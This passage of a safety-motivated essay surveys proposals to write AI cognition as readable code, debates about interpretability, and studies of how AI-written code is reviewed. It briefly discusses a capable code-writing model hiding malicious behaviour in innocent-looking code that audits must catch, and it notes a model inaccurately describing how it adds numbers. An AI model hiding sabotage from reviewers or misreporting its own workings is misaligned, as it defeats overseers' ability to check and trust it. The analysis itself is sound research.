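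Explicit roles can also make a network easier to check. One network with built-in tensor products answered questions about Wikipedia articles, some of which mentioned the television character Dr. Who. It sometimes assigned the "Who" in his name the filler for the question word, as in "Who died?", and was then five times more likely to answer incorrectly. A researcher could therefore trace an error to a particular misreading, much as a programmer might trace a bug to a wrong value in a variable.

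Recent work extends the idea to networks not designed around roles and fillers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* presents evidence that tensor products can approximate networks' internal vectors, and uses this to explain several interpretability methods. A good approximation alone is weaker evidence than the "twice" and "thrice" experiment, because a flexible formula might fit the vectors without describing how the network uses them.

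Rothschild draws a different lesson in *The New Associationism*. Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed learning in networks as "a sort of statistical modeling", too weak to acquire systematic rules. Rothschild replies that the same basic process of gradually correcting errors has now produced systems that write, generate images and play games at a superhuman level. The argument that associative learning can't produce structured thought has therefore nearly collapsed. But the trained system doesn't have to be associative itself. Slowly adjusting weights during training can create a system that reasons quickly and flexibly afterwards, so associationism could be right about how a mind learns even if the mind then thinks in symbols. Rothschild says that whether this applies to people depends on whether AI turns out to be a good model of human learning. That is still uncertain, not least because language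 models train on trillions of words, while Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner gets between 10 million and 100 million.

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argue in *The Best Game in Town* (2023) that a language of thought is still the best explanation of a wide range of findings about people and animals. They list six properties of a language of thought, including separate parts, roles independent of what fills them, and logical operators such as "not" and "or". Their evidence comes from vision, infants, animals and automatic judgements, as well as deliberate reasoning. For example, after briefly seeing several objects, people can forget the colour of one while still remembering its orientation, which suggests that memory stores the two as separate parts. Some infants and animals that can't use language also seem to reason by elimination. This evidence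 is harder to undermine with neural networks than evidence of systematic behaviour alone, because it concerns the form in which minds store information. But it is evidence about evolved minds, and an AI system could follow the same rules in some other way.

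## What would it mean to write cognition as code?

Engineers who want an AI system to follow rules could write the rules themselves instead of relying on a neural network to learn them. Four recent proposals would put far more of a system's thinking into code than developers do today. All four come from people who fear that advanced AI will be dangerous if nobody understands how it works, but the proposals differ on what to write as code, who should write it and what to leave to training.

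| Proposal | What becomes code | Who writes it | What stays learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive software | Programs that call a language model for single steps | Developers, helped by language models | The language model |
| Constructability | Eventually the whole AI | Language models, with tests and reviewers checking each change | Small networks at first, then ideally nothing |
| Designed learning algorithms | The methods for learning and planning | Researchers | The world model |
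| Synthesised world model | The world model | An automatic process that nobody has designed yet | Nothing in the finished model |

The world model is the part of a system that predicts how its surroundings behave and respond to actions. None of the proposals relies on programmers typing in everything an AI needs to know, which is what Cyc's staff tried to do.

### Programs that call a language model

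The AI safety company Conjecture proposed "cognitive software". *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) describes it as software for work that a manager could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but that no one can yet express in ordinary code.

Leahy and Alfour start their case with testing. They retell a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database program, in which changing one line meant running millions of tests for days and then dealing with the thousands that failed. They argue that AI developers are worse off, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one part of the program by itself. Developers of a network mostly have to test the whole thing, and improving its behaviour on one test often makes it worse on another. But the example also shows a problem with explicit code. Oracle's program is explicit code, and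 according to the employee's account nobody understands it either, so Leahy and Alfour need the code to be simple as well.

They also want to trace responsibility. If a social network's hand-written recommendation program had a line that cut the popularity of an ethnic minority by 10%, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. When a trained neural network has the same effect, the company can blame the algorithm. The hand-written example is easy because the line names the minority. A program that ranked posts by the author's postcode could do similar harm without mentioning ethnicity, and a court would then need statistics about its effects, as it would for a neural network.

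The third argument is that writing cognition as code would tie capability to understanding. Developers who add more features to ordinary software than they can understand eventually find that every change breaks something, and they have to stop. A network can keep improving with more data and computing power even if its developers understand it no better. Leahy and Alfour want AI development to face the same limit as ordinary software. They accept that this assumes people choose not to race directly towards superintelligence, since a developer who ignored the limit could get ahead.

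The technical plan leaves the language model in place and puts code around it. On Conjecture's platform, Tactics, a single line could ask a model a question and store the answer in a variable. A refund program in that style might look like this:

```
answer = $do("Does this email ask for a refund? Say yes or no: " + email)
if answer == "yes" and days_since_purchase <= 30:
    send_refund(order)
```

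Anyone can read and test the 30-day limit, but a neural network decides whether the email asks for a refund, and that decision is as opaque as before.

Conjecture also designed a language called CTAC, about halfway between a programming language and written requests to a model. It drew on a language for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One command in that language tries a step in a proof and undoes it if it fails. Possible additions to CTAC included `reflect`, which would have a model comment on the program's recent steps, and `reify`, which would turn a record of those steps into a reusable program.

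To cover more tasks, the model would write new code, as in Voyager, a system that plays the video game Minecraft. The language model GPT-4 writes short programs called skills, and later skills can call earlier ones. The model acts in the game only through these programs, so people can read them before they run, pause them while they run, or study a record of what they did. But the collection soon became untidy. Leahy and Alfour contrast sensible skills such as `mineCoalOre` with later ones such as `mineFiveCoalOresV2`. Although the programming language has variables, GPT-4 didn't always use them where a good programmer would have, for example to write a single skill, `mine(block, count)`, that works for any block and any number.

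Leahy and Alfour acknowledge that code is poorly suited to quick automatic responses, style, and facts that a model should draw on in every task. For these, they would teach the network one thing at a time, check how the new knowledge had spread, and undo the change if necessary. Ideally, they would start from an "empty language model" trained on patterns but not facts, though they couldn't afford to build one. Patterns and facts may also be hard to separate. To work out what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader needs to know that large things don't fit into small ones, which is arguably both a pattern and a fact.

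The final phase, cognitive emulation, would solve problems by the same steps that people use, such as the proof techniques mathematicians teach one another. Leahy and Alfour postponed their account of what human cognition consists of, so this phase had no design. In 2025 Conjecture was still looking for partners on its *Tactics* page. In March 2026, about 15 months after the roadmap appeared, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Start-ups close for many reasons, so the closure is only weak evidence against the idea.

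Anthropic's *Making agentic workflows trustworthy and verifiable with a custom DSL* (2026) describes a similar design, a research assistant in which one component writes a plan in a small special-purpose language, another interprets it, and several models carry out the tasks. The language is deliberately too limited to express every possible program, which can allow a check in advance that a plan will finish. Syme (2025), in *On Natural Language Programming*, argues instead that well-written ordinary language is now enough to guide computers through useful tasks repeatedly. If so, the intern's sheet of paper is already the program. Everyone could read it, but a network would still interpret every sentence, so it wouldn't determine what the system does the way explicit code does.

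### An AI built through reviewed changes

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon made a more ambitious proposal in 2024, called constructability. Language models would write the AI itself in plain code, and developers would release only that code. Segerie and Gédéon also call the idea "AI safety via pull request". A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other people review before it takes effect.

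The process replaces gradient descent with a loop of such changes. For a program that plays the board game Go, it would work like this:

1. The current program plays a game.
2. KataGo, a strong Go-playing network, flags the moves that lost the game and predicts better ones.
3. A language model explains why a better move is better.
4. Another model works the explanation into the program's code.
5. Automatic tests, simulations and reviewers check the change before it becomes part of the program.

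Gradient descent might adjust every weight after a loss and give no reason for any of the adjustments. In this loop, each change comes with an explanation. If the spam program from the first section missed a message offering a "pr1ze", for example, a model might propose this line:

```
text = text.replace("1", "i")    # catches "pr1ze"
```

A reviewer could see what the line is for, and a careful one would also notice that it turns "$100" into "$i00", which would break any later rule about sums of money.

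Segerie and Gédéon cite Voyager as a precedent. Voyager writes its skills while it plays, whereas they would check the whole program before releasing it, remove dangerous skills such as fighting people, and allow no further learning. Their other main example is Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions, the code that scores a robot's behaviour during training. Eureka's functions outperformed those of human experts and stayed short as they improved, although it had once seemed that no hand-written function could capture a proper backflip as well as a score learned from people's judgements. The chess engine Stockfish also became much stronger without its code growing much longer.

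Neither Eureka nor Voyager shows that code can replace a network in perception. Eureka writes the scoring rule, but a network still learns the behaviour. Voyager's programs give commands through a software interface, so they never have to recognise a tree from its pixels. For Segerie and Gédéon, the main uncertainty is whether plain code, or code with a few small networks, can match AlphaZero (a network that taught itself Go and chess) or GPT-2. They take some encouragement from research that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. This suggests that at least some of what a network learns can be separated into pieces, although someone would still have to code them.

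They also estimate how much code this would take. A person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At 10 lines of code each, that is 100 million lines, which they give as the size of Apple's macOS operating system. The number of concepts is generous, since it allows no time for sleep. The number of lines per concept is much less certain. Ten lines might be enough for "refund", but nobody has written ten lines that identify cats in photographs. The estimate also leaves out the connections between concepts, and 10 million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs.

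Segerie and Gédéon tried a small version of the idea on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They asked the language model Claude to build a graph of things and their parts. In one branch, company information and safety warnings were parts of "signs posted", which was part of "temporary fence". The graph grew with each picture, and they worried that it would become unmanageable. A large trained network called Segment Anything divided photographs into regions.

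To recognise one kind of flower, they used a simpler graph. They trained one small network to detect petals and another to detect the central disk, then built on these to train a detector for flower heads, which was 85% accurate. The full system was 76% accurate at telling the flower from other pictures. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half the pictures showed the flower. An ordinary small network scored 92%, so the structured system made three times as many mistakes.

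The relative size of the two systems is unclear. The results give a limit of 1,000 parameters per network, but the description of the method gives 1,000 neurons. A reader asked whether one of the units was a typo, since a network with 1,000 neurons usually has far more than 1,000 parameters. The structured system did worse, even though it used several networks and so may have been larger overall.

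This experiment tested whether small networks work well inside a structure that someone has specified, and the structure reduced accuracy. Nobody wrote code to recognise a petal. One small trial can't settle whether constructability would work, but it gives no support for the harder step of replacing the small networks with plain code. A reader suggested trying text instead, by rewriting a tiny language model trained on children's stories as code, then changing that code to guarantee something about how the child and parent characters treat each other.

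The model that writes the code is also a risk, because it has to be very capable and nobody can guarantee that it is safe. Segerie and Gédéon would therefore keep it isolated and release only code that passed an audit. Another reader pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent or slightly careless. To catch this reliably, an audit would have to catch every bug. Strict style rules would help. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, requires almost every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that a checking program can confirm. Segerie and Gédéon's standard for testing is the database SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code.

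### Designing the learner or synthesising the result

In *Goal*, Johannes C. Mayer proposes writing less of the system by hand. Researchers would design the algorithms that build a world model, plan with it and combine what it contains. These algorithms would never change, and only the world model would grow as the system learned.

A critic replied that writing facts such as "tires are black" into the source code by hand would be an impossibly large job, and that a learning algorithm that discovered them instead would produce an enormous store of links between unlabelled items. Mayer accepted the use of a learning algorithm but argued that a designer who understood it could make it store knowledge in more orderly forms, much as banning certain commands makes programs easier to follow.

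The critic also pointed out that machine learning already works this way. People wrote and understand the code for backpropagation and for running a network, and only the weights are obscure. Mayer answered that better-designed algorithms would give people better controls, such as a limit on how many steps ahead a search looks. But nobody knows how far ahead a system has to look to find a dangerous plan, and such a plan might be simpler than the intended one. Mayer's proposal therefore differs from current practice only if the new algorithm produces a world model that is easier to understand than a network's weights, and Mayer hasn't yet specified such an algorithm.

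In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis proposes building a world model automatically by compressing a large body of data into the shortest possible description in a language people can read, such as Python. A good compressor stores shared information only once, so Ruthenis expects the description to have layers, with general concepts at the top and details below.

The choice of language matters. For example, the first 1,000 square numbers take 5,543 digits to write out in full, but the Python expression `[n*n for n in range(1, 1001)]` produces them with 29 characters. A network might predict them too, but 2,000 weights of four digits each would take 8,000 digits, more than the list. A process that minimised length in Python would produce the readable formula.

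Python may be a clumsy way to describe much of the world, and the process might work better if it defined and used a new language. Ruthenis argues that the most efficient way to define it would be a chain of short definitions, each simple once the reader understands the earlier ones. Interpreting the result would still be hard, like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at the same time.

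Finding a short program is much harder than recognising one. There are about 10⁵⁷ possible strings of 29 keyboard characters, so no computer could try them all. Ruthenis agrees that searching directly through symbolic structures is a bad way to learn, and blames such searches for the failures of earlier symbolic systems. A new learning process could use any method as long as its output was symbolic.

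The method has yet to be invented. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed for one part of it, learning an abstraction from many examples of its components, such as a cell from its molecules. Recognising a familiar abstraction in new data has no formal definition yet, and work on dividing raw data into suitable examples has barely begun. These problems depend on one another, because a system needs matching examples to learn an abstraction but must already know some abstractions to tell which examples match.

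A researcher familiar with program synthesis objected that the plan would need a revolution in that field, where people have worked on layered representations for decades. Ruthenis replied that a different theory might make the problem much easier, just as inventors built fast cars without breeding faster horses. That possibility is a reason to try the approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach will work.

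Ruthenis's main evidence is that people already have world models they can understand. They think of a body in terms of organs, and an organ in terms of cells, so they never have to hold too much in mind at once. However, this applies best to what people can explain. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but no one can state a rule that would find cats in photographs. Ruthenis acknowledges that some parts of human world models may be accessible only to intuition, but considers the models symbolic enough anyway. That may be true for the intended uses, which include biology and mathematics, but the intuitive parts matter more to anyone who wants code to take over a network's perception.

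### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made a more general objection in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use growing computing power repeatedly beat methods that relied on human knowledge of a subject. Deep search beat programs built around chess expertise, and learning from data overtook hand-designed methods in speech and vision. Building in expert knowledge usually helped at first but later held back progress.

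Segerie and Gédéon reply that the essay shows a need for computing power and search, not for deep learning. Their loop could use a lot of both, because language models could propose and test millions of changes. This reasonably answers the objection that constructability relies on human expertise, but it doesn't show that the loop would use the computing power well. Unlike backpropagation, a failed test doesn't show what to change, so a model has to work that out.

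Sutton's objection applies more strongly to Conjecture's cognitive emulation, which would deliberately copy human ways of solving problems. Mayer's plan is much closer to Sutton's recommendation to build in only general methods for discovering the world's complexity. Ruthenis also avoids writing knowledge by hand and builds in little beyond a preference for descriptions that are short in a language people can read.

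### What changes when AI writes the code?

The labour of writing so much code is no longer a strong objection. Suppose a language model writes 100 tokens a second and a line of code takes 10 tokens. A hundred copies of the model would write 100 million lines in about 28 hours. Writing tests at SQLite's ratio of test code to program code would take them almost two years. If reviewers read 200 lines an hour, reading the program once would take 250 people about a year. A large company could afford this, but the reviewers could read every line without understanding how the lines work together.

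In mathematics, a computer can check such code exactly. In 2012, after about six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished writing a proof of the odd order theorem, a major result in algebra, in a form that the proof assistant Coq could check. Language models can now also write proofs that a computer can check.

A model that translates a published proof has two advantages over the author of a cat recogniser. Mathematicians have already put the argument into words, whereas nobody has put into words how to tell a cat from its pixels. The proof checker also accepts or rejects each step, so nobody has to trust the model. A cat recogniser is usually tested on a set of labelled photographs, and a program could pass that test and still fail on the next picture.

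AI-written code therefore answers half of the dilemma put to Mayer. A language model could quickly write millions of statements like "tires are black". It would find it much harder to write down how a tire looks at dusk in the rain, because a network can often do things that it can't describe. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly said that it adds numbers by the method taught in school. Code based on that account would still have worked, because the school method gives correct sums, but there is no such standard method for recognising a tire.

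## Would code that matched a neural network still be readable?

Even if a language model wrote code that did everything a large neural network does, people might be unable to read it. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who put the dilemma about black tires to Mayer, argues that the result would be unreadable whether programmers wrote the facts by hand or an algorithm learned them. If programmers somehow managed to write every such fact by hand, the code would still have to allow for the many types of tire, the ones that aren't black, and the black ones that don't look black when muddy. A learning algorithm would instead fill a huge data structure with entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36".

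Byrnes doubts that making the data structure smaller would solve the problem. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. A system with only 175,000 would be much easier to study, but it would have fewer than nine parameters for each of the roughly 20,000 words the average adult knows. Those for "tire" would have to cover the word's meaning and everything else the system knows about tires.

Mayer replied that a list of numbered entities would already be progress, since researchers understood so little of the structure inside networks. Mayer pointed to a small network that does clock arithmetic by a roundabout method, when one line of Python does the same job plainly. Byrnes answered that this line has no unlabelled parameters, so it is a poor guide to a system that has to deal with the real world. Byrnes argued that 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names would be only slightly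 easier to understand than an image-recognition network with 100 million weights.

These figures are guesses, and nobody has written the Python version. Mayer thought some older image-recognition programs had only a few hundred lines, though they were less accurate than networks. Byrnes replied that a few hundred lines can't be enough, because people easily recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object. Even one line per kind would make the program a hundred times longer.

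### How much of the meaning is in the names?

Code often looks readable because its variables have helpful names. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that the names make people overestimate how much they understand. The essay's example is a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on cause and effect. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The left column below lists the links in the diagram, and the right column lists the same links with random strings for names:

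```
season    -> sprinkler          x7 -> q2
season    -> rain               x7 -> m9
sprinkler -> wet                q2 -> k4
rain      -> wet                m9 -> k4
wet       -> slippery           k4 -> z1
```

A computer treats the two versions identically because the calculations don't use the names. The same diagram could describe how the season affects someone's exercise and bedroom temperature, how these affect their sleep, and how sleep affects their work the next day.

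A name can also be wrong. The spam program in the first section sets `money_talk` to true for any email that contains "prize", including one about a neighbour's prize-winning roses. The programmer named the variable for what they hoped it would detect, and only tests on real emails can show how well it does so. Wentworth points out that when interpretability researchers find a node that seems to respond to trees, they have to check whether it really does, and that a variable called `tree` needs the same check. Wentworth even considers it lucky that networks are ahead of the alternatives, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled node means.

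Wentworth is right that a name guarantees nothing, but the version with random names is still partly readable. A reader can see that x7 affects z1 only through k4, so holding k4 fixed would stop x7 from affecting z1. xuan, an MIT researcher in probabilistic programming (writing models of uncertain events as programs), calls this structural interpretability, as distinct from the kind that depends on names. One system xuan cites writes short programs that describe how a quantity changes over time. A reader can tell from such a program whether the quantity follows a trend, repeats or changes abruptly.

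Names are also easier to recover in some programs than in others. If someone scrambled the names in the spam program, a reader could soon work them out, because every variable is a step or two away from something familiar, such as the sender's address or the word "prize". A program that recognises cats starts from the brightness of individual pixels and may take thousands of steps to calculate anything that has an ordinary name.

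Language models can already suggest names for the variables in scrambled code, and xuan expects they could do the same for code that a learning algorithm has written. Byrnes doubts this would work for everything a powerful AI knows. It's hard to name in English each of the hunches that guide a leading physicist through a calculation, or that guided Martin Luther King when he wrote a speech.

Byrnes largely agreed with Wentworth's essay but found its title too strong, because it ignored the number of unlabelled parameters. A system that needs 5 of them is obviously easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is understandable in practice. At one parameter a second, a person could read 5,000 in under an hour and a half, while a trillion would take about 32,000 years. Code could therefore be a thousand times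 more compact than a network and still be far too large for anyone to read.

### Does the difficulty come from the subject?

1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that if the world is complicated, any system that knows a lot about it will be complicated too. Networks that process images learn detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and then faces. Language covers far more than images do, because people can write about anything that exists, used to exist or couldn't possibly exist. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any system able to predict human writing as well as GPT-4 would be about as hard to understand at first, whatever its developers made it from.

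The essay also argues that matrices are easier to study than the other systems known to be capable of general intelligence. Researchers can copy every number in a matrix, and the calculations happen in a fixed order, whereas brain cells fire at their own times and even one connection is hard to measure. Researchers have also had some success with matrices, such as editing a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and redirecting a maze-solving program by changing a single activation.

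Nobody can test the prediction yet, because nobody has built a different kind of system that predicts text as well as neural networks do. 1a3orn's comparison with brains is also less relevant to the proposals for explicit code, because their supporters want something easier to understand than either a brain or a matrix.

Another of 1a3orn's comparisons partly supports these proposals. 1a3orn imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's huge tables of observations and decides that the movements of the stars are beyond understanding. Johannes Kepler soon used those tables to discover his three laws of planetary motion, which fit on a postcard. If a few general laws could replace most of a network's weights, code could be far shorter than the network. This is plausible for subjects such as arithmetic and mechanics, but much less plausible for vocabulary, place names or what people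 wear to weddings. No law predicts that the French word for a dog is "chien", so any system that can use French has to store that fact somewhere.

### Would a short learning program stay simple?

Perhaps the learning algorithm could be short and elegant, even if what it learns is not. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, considers the hope of making AI safe by writing a beautiful algorithm for intelligence. Wyeth thinks that a fairly short algorithm is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise". The reasoning comes from data compression, where any pattern left in a file can be used to shorten it, so a perfectly compressed file has no patterns and looks random. If understanding something means finding a compressed description of it, a system that understands a great deal would look random from the outside.

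Wyeth describes the essay as intuitive speculation, and this part needs qualifying because data without patterns can still be readable. The numbers in a telephone directory are nearly random, but anyone can look one up. But compression does remove much of what helps people read code, such as long names, comments and steps written out in full. Programmers sometimes compete to write the shortest program for a task, and even other experts struggle to follow the winning entries. This is a problem for the plan in *Research Agenda* to search for the shortest description of the world in a readable language, because the shortest description probably won't be the most readable.

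Wyeth also cites a theorem by Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, studied programs that read the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it gets every digit right. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg proved that if a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, then

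complexity of the predictor > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or on the predictor.

The proof uses a sequence built to contradict the predictor at every step:

```
seen = []
repeat forever:
    digit = 1 - predict(seen)
    add digit to the end of seen
```

Suppose the predictor always predicts that the last digit will repeat, and starts by predicting 0. The sequence is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and every prediction is wrong. A predictor that copies the digit from two places back would learn this sequence. But the same program, applied to that predictor, produces 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, and every prediction is wrong again.

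The program that generates the contradicting sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence can be only slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, then this sequence, which it can't learn, must have a complexity above n. The predictor's complexity therefore can't be much below n. The same argument applies to predictors that give probabilities instead of definite answers, because the program can always choose the digit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability.

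Legg's theorem applies only to a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. It is often taken to mean that an AI must be as complicated as the world it predicts, but a simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with 0s forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million.

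The sequences that require a complex predictor are also practically impossible to compute. Legg showed that one short program can learn any sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, once n is large enough. It runs every program of up to n digits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and looks for one whose output fits the digits so far. A short learner for ordinary sequences is therefore possible in theory, but this one is far too slow to use, since it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps after only 100 digits. Legg adds that a similar theorem holds for measures of complexity that include running time.

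Legg's theorem also concerns the predictor's own code, not what it has stored after reading the data. Wyeth addresses this by applying the theorem to a trained language model, which is itself a predictor that learns new patterns from the text it is given. But the theorem only rules out a short program that can learn every sequence up to some high complexity. No language model can do that, so the theorem doesn't imply a minimum size for one. Byrnes's point about the number of unrelated facts is better evidence that a system for the actual world must be large.

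### Restricting how a system is built

A large system might still be trustworthy if its developers allowed only certain ways of building it. Leahy, of Conjecture, argues that people in any field make complex things secure by restricting how they are built from the start, rather than building them by any means available and trying to secure them afterwards. Proving a program secure can be fairly easy if its programmers wrote it in a suitable language with that proof in mind. It is extremely hard for a compiled program found on the internet, and Leahy expects it to be at least as hard for a neural network made of 175 billion trained numbers.

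Leahy's example of the difficulty is the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a program that anyone can read:

```
while n is not 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    otherwise:     n = 3 * n + 1
```

Starting from 6, the program goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and stops at 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The conjecture is that the program stops for every positive whole number, and mathematicians had been unable to prove it when Leahy gave the example. Leahy proposes using methods that never produce a program with such a problem. For example, if the first line were "repeat at most 1,000 times", the program would obviously always stop.

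Leahy first wrote that nobody could prove anything about the conjecture, but accepted a correction from another forum user. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that for large enough n, at least n^0.84 of the numbers from 1 to n eventually reach 1. Computers have also checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, which includes every number that fits in the 64 binary digits programs commonly use for whole numbers. So an engineer can often guarantee what a particular program needs without a general proof. The example still illustrates Leahy's point well, because even these partial results took great effort for a three-line program.

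Mayer hopes to restrict a learning algorithm in a similar way. Someone who understood exactly how the algorithm stored concepts could limit the system to the concepts it needed for its task. A system that designed engines might then have no concept of human psychology, and so be unable to plan how to manipulate people. Byrnes replied that an algorithm that can look at a street and discover cars will discover people in the same way. To remove the concept of people, the designer would first have to find it, which requires a readable world model. Removing people from the training data instead would cause other problems.

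Mayer also suggested that software could rewrite a learned program into equivalent forms and keep the ones that people find easiest to follow. Byrnes thought this would only turn something "even more inscrutable" into something "inscrutable", because no rewriting can make a program simpler than its job allows. Nobody knows how close learned programs already are to that limit.

A recent proof shows how well restricted construction can work on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. AI agents wrote the proof in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group whose members helped build the project's platform. Reading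 it full-time at 200 lines an hour would take more than 30 years.

Readers can trust the proof without reading it. Lean checked every step, and Anthropic reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the final theorem matches the statement in Lean's main library, so the agents had not proved something easier by mistake. Readers still need to trust the checking software and the axioms, and to read the theorem's one-line statement.

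The method depends on that one line, and nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to give honest advice or to avoid harming anyone. Byrnes adds that a proof can't establish what an AI will do in the real world, because the real world isn't part of the formal system. Engineers could still prove that a program always stops, or that it never opens a particular file. Legg showed that, above a certain complexity, no consistent set of axioms can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. This doesn't rule out proofs of narrower properties, which are usually the ones engineers need.

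### Large programs that teams do understand

Some very large programs are readable without a formal proof. xuan's examples are the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects; RenderMan, which Pixar uses to calculate how light falls on a scene; and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread around the world. Each may be too complex for one person to understand completely, but teams write, correct and improve them. xuan considers such programs far more interpretable and useful than learned neural models. They are good evidence that a model doesn't have to be small to be readable.

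However, these programs contain much less information about the world than a language model does. RenderMan can calculate how a tire looks at dusk in the rain, but only after an artist has specified the tire's shape, colour and surface. GLEAMviz needs data about where people live and how they travel. The programs contain general laws, such as those of optics, and get the particular facts from elsewhere. They also work in the opposite direction from perception. A network that recognises tires has to turn pixels into a description, which is the reverse of what RenderMan does.

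Byrnes accepts that a readable model can be useful, but doubts that one could be enough for an AI with general human abilities. xuan thinks readability probably reduces performance on low-level visual patterns, but may not for things with a clear structure of parts, such as furniture. xuan also acknowledges that people wrote these simulators, and that software that could learn to write similar ones was still at an early stage in 2022. Language models have since become much better at programming.

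### What would readability buy?

People could read every line of a program and still be surprised by what it does, as the Collatz program shows. A commenter on Wyeth's essay noted that even very simple systems can behave in complex and unpredictable ways, especially if they can modify themselves. In larger programs, parts that work well separately can also interact badly. For example, a refund program might refund anyone who complains about a late parcel, while a delivery program delays parcels to customers who often complain. Together they could delay and refund the same customer's orders indefinitely, even though neither contains a mistake.

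Byrnes tests how much a readable format would help with safety. Suppose an AI stores its knowledge in a well-understood form, such as a diagram like the sprinkler one, and someone tries to use it to explain the difference between advising a person and manipulating them. Byrnes expects the format to help very little, because both involve predicting how words will affect the person, and they differ in purpose and in what the person would accept. Mayer agrees that understanding how intelligence works wouldn't automatically make AI safe, but considers it the most basic requirement for reasoning about a system at all.

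They are partly talking about different benefits. Readable code would help people find out what an AI does, though it wouldn't settle what the AI should do. Doctors in the pneumonia project could reject the rule about asthma because they could read it. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested that a well-understood design could block particular failures. For instance, an AI that ignored extremely small probabilities couldn't fall for a stranger's promise of an astronomical reward. But a safe system has to avoid every serious failure, including those nobody has thought of.

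### Who reads code that AI has written?

Code gives these benefits only if someone examines it, and AI now writes code faster than people can review it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that in early 2026, managers at software companies began saying that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

Judging from public records, much of this code appears to get no review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 61% had no recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed 23%, and a person had helped review the remaining 16%.

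It would be easy to blame this on the code's having come from AI, but people's code fared little better. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects that received both kinds of pull request, the results were similar:

| Recorded review | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI agents only | 41% | 35% |
| By at least one person | 30% | 31% |

About 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Most of the rest counted as human review, but this category included brief remarks such as "thanks" as well as detailed criticism, so the figures probably overstate how carefully people examined the code.

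When people do discuss AI-written code, they seem to find it slightly harder to reach agreement. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-written code than about code written by people. Over 95% of the AI agents' comments concerned defects or possible improvements. Human reviewers also asked for explanations and shared knowledge about the project, which matters if the aim is code that works and that people understand.

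Programmers report being more cautious about AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving it. If they were still unsure about a change at the end of a review, 44% would block it if it was AI-written, compared with 19% if it was written by a person. But people may review code less carefully than they say they do.

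Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept changes to code. The experiment varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the code to a person or to AI. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Code that matched a large neural network would probably be much more complex than the examples in the experiment, so people might make the most mistakes on the code that most needed review.

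AI reviewers could read far more code than people can, but they also miss many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 174 real changes, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best systems found about a third of these defects and nearly half of the most serious ones. Every model did better when asked to criticise and revise its own review. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful in other ways, so a team could easily overrate a reviewer that makes sensible suggestions. The models tested were a generation or more behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, which may well do better.

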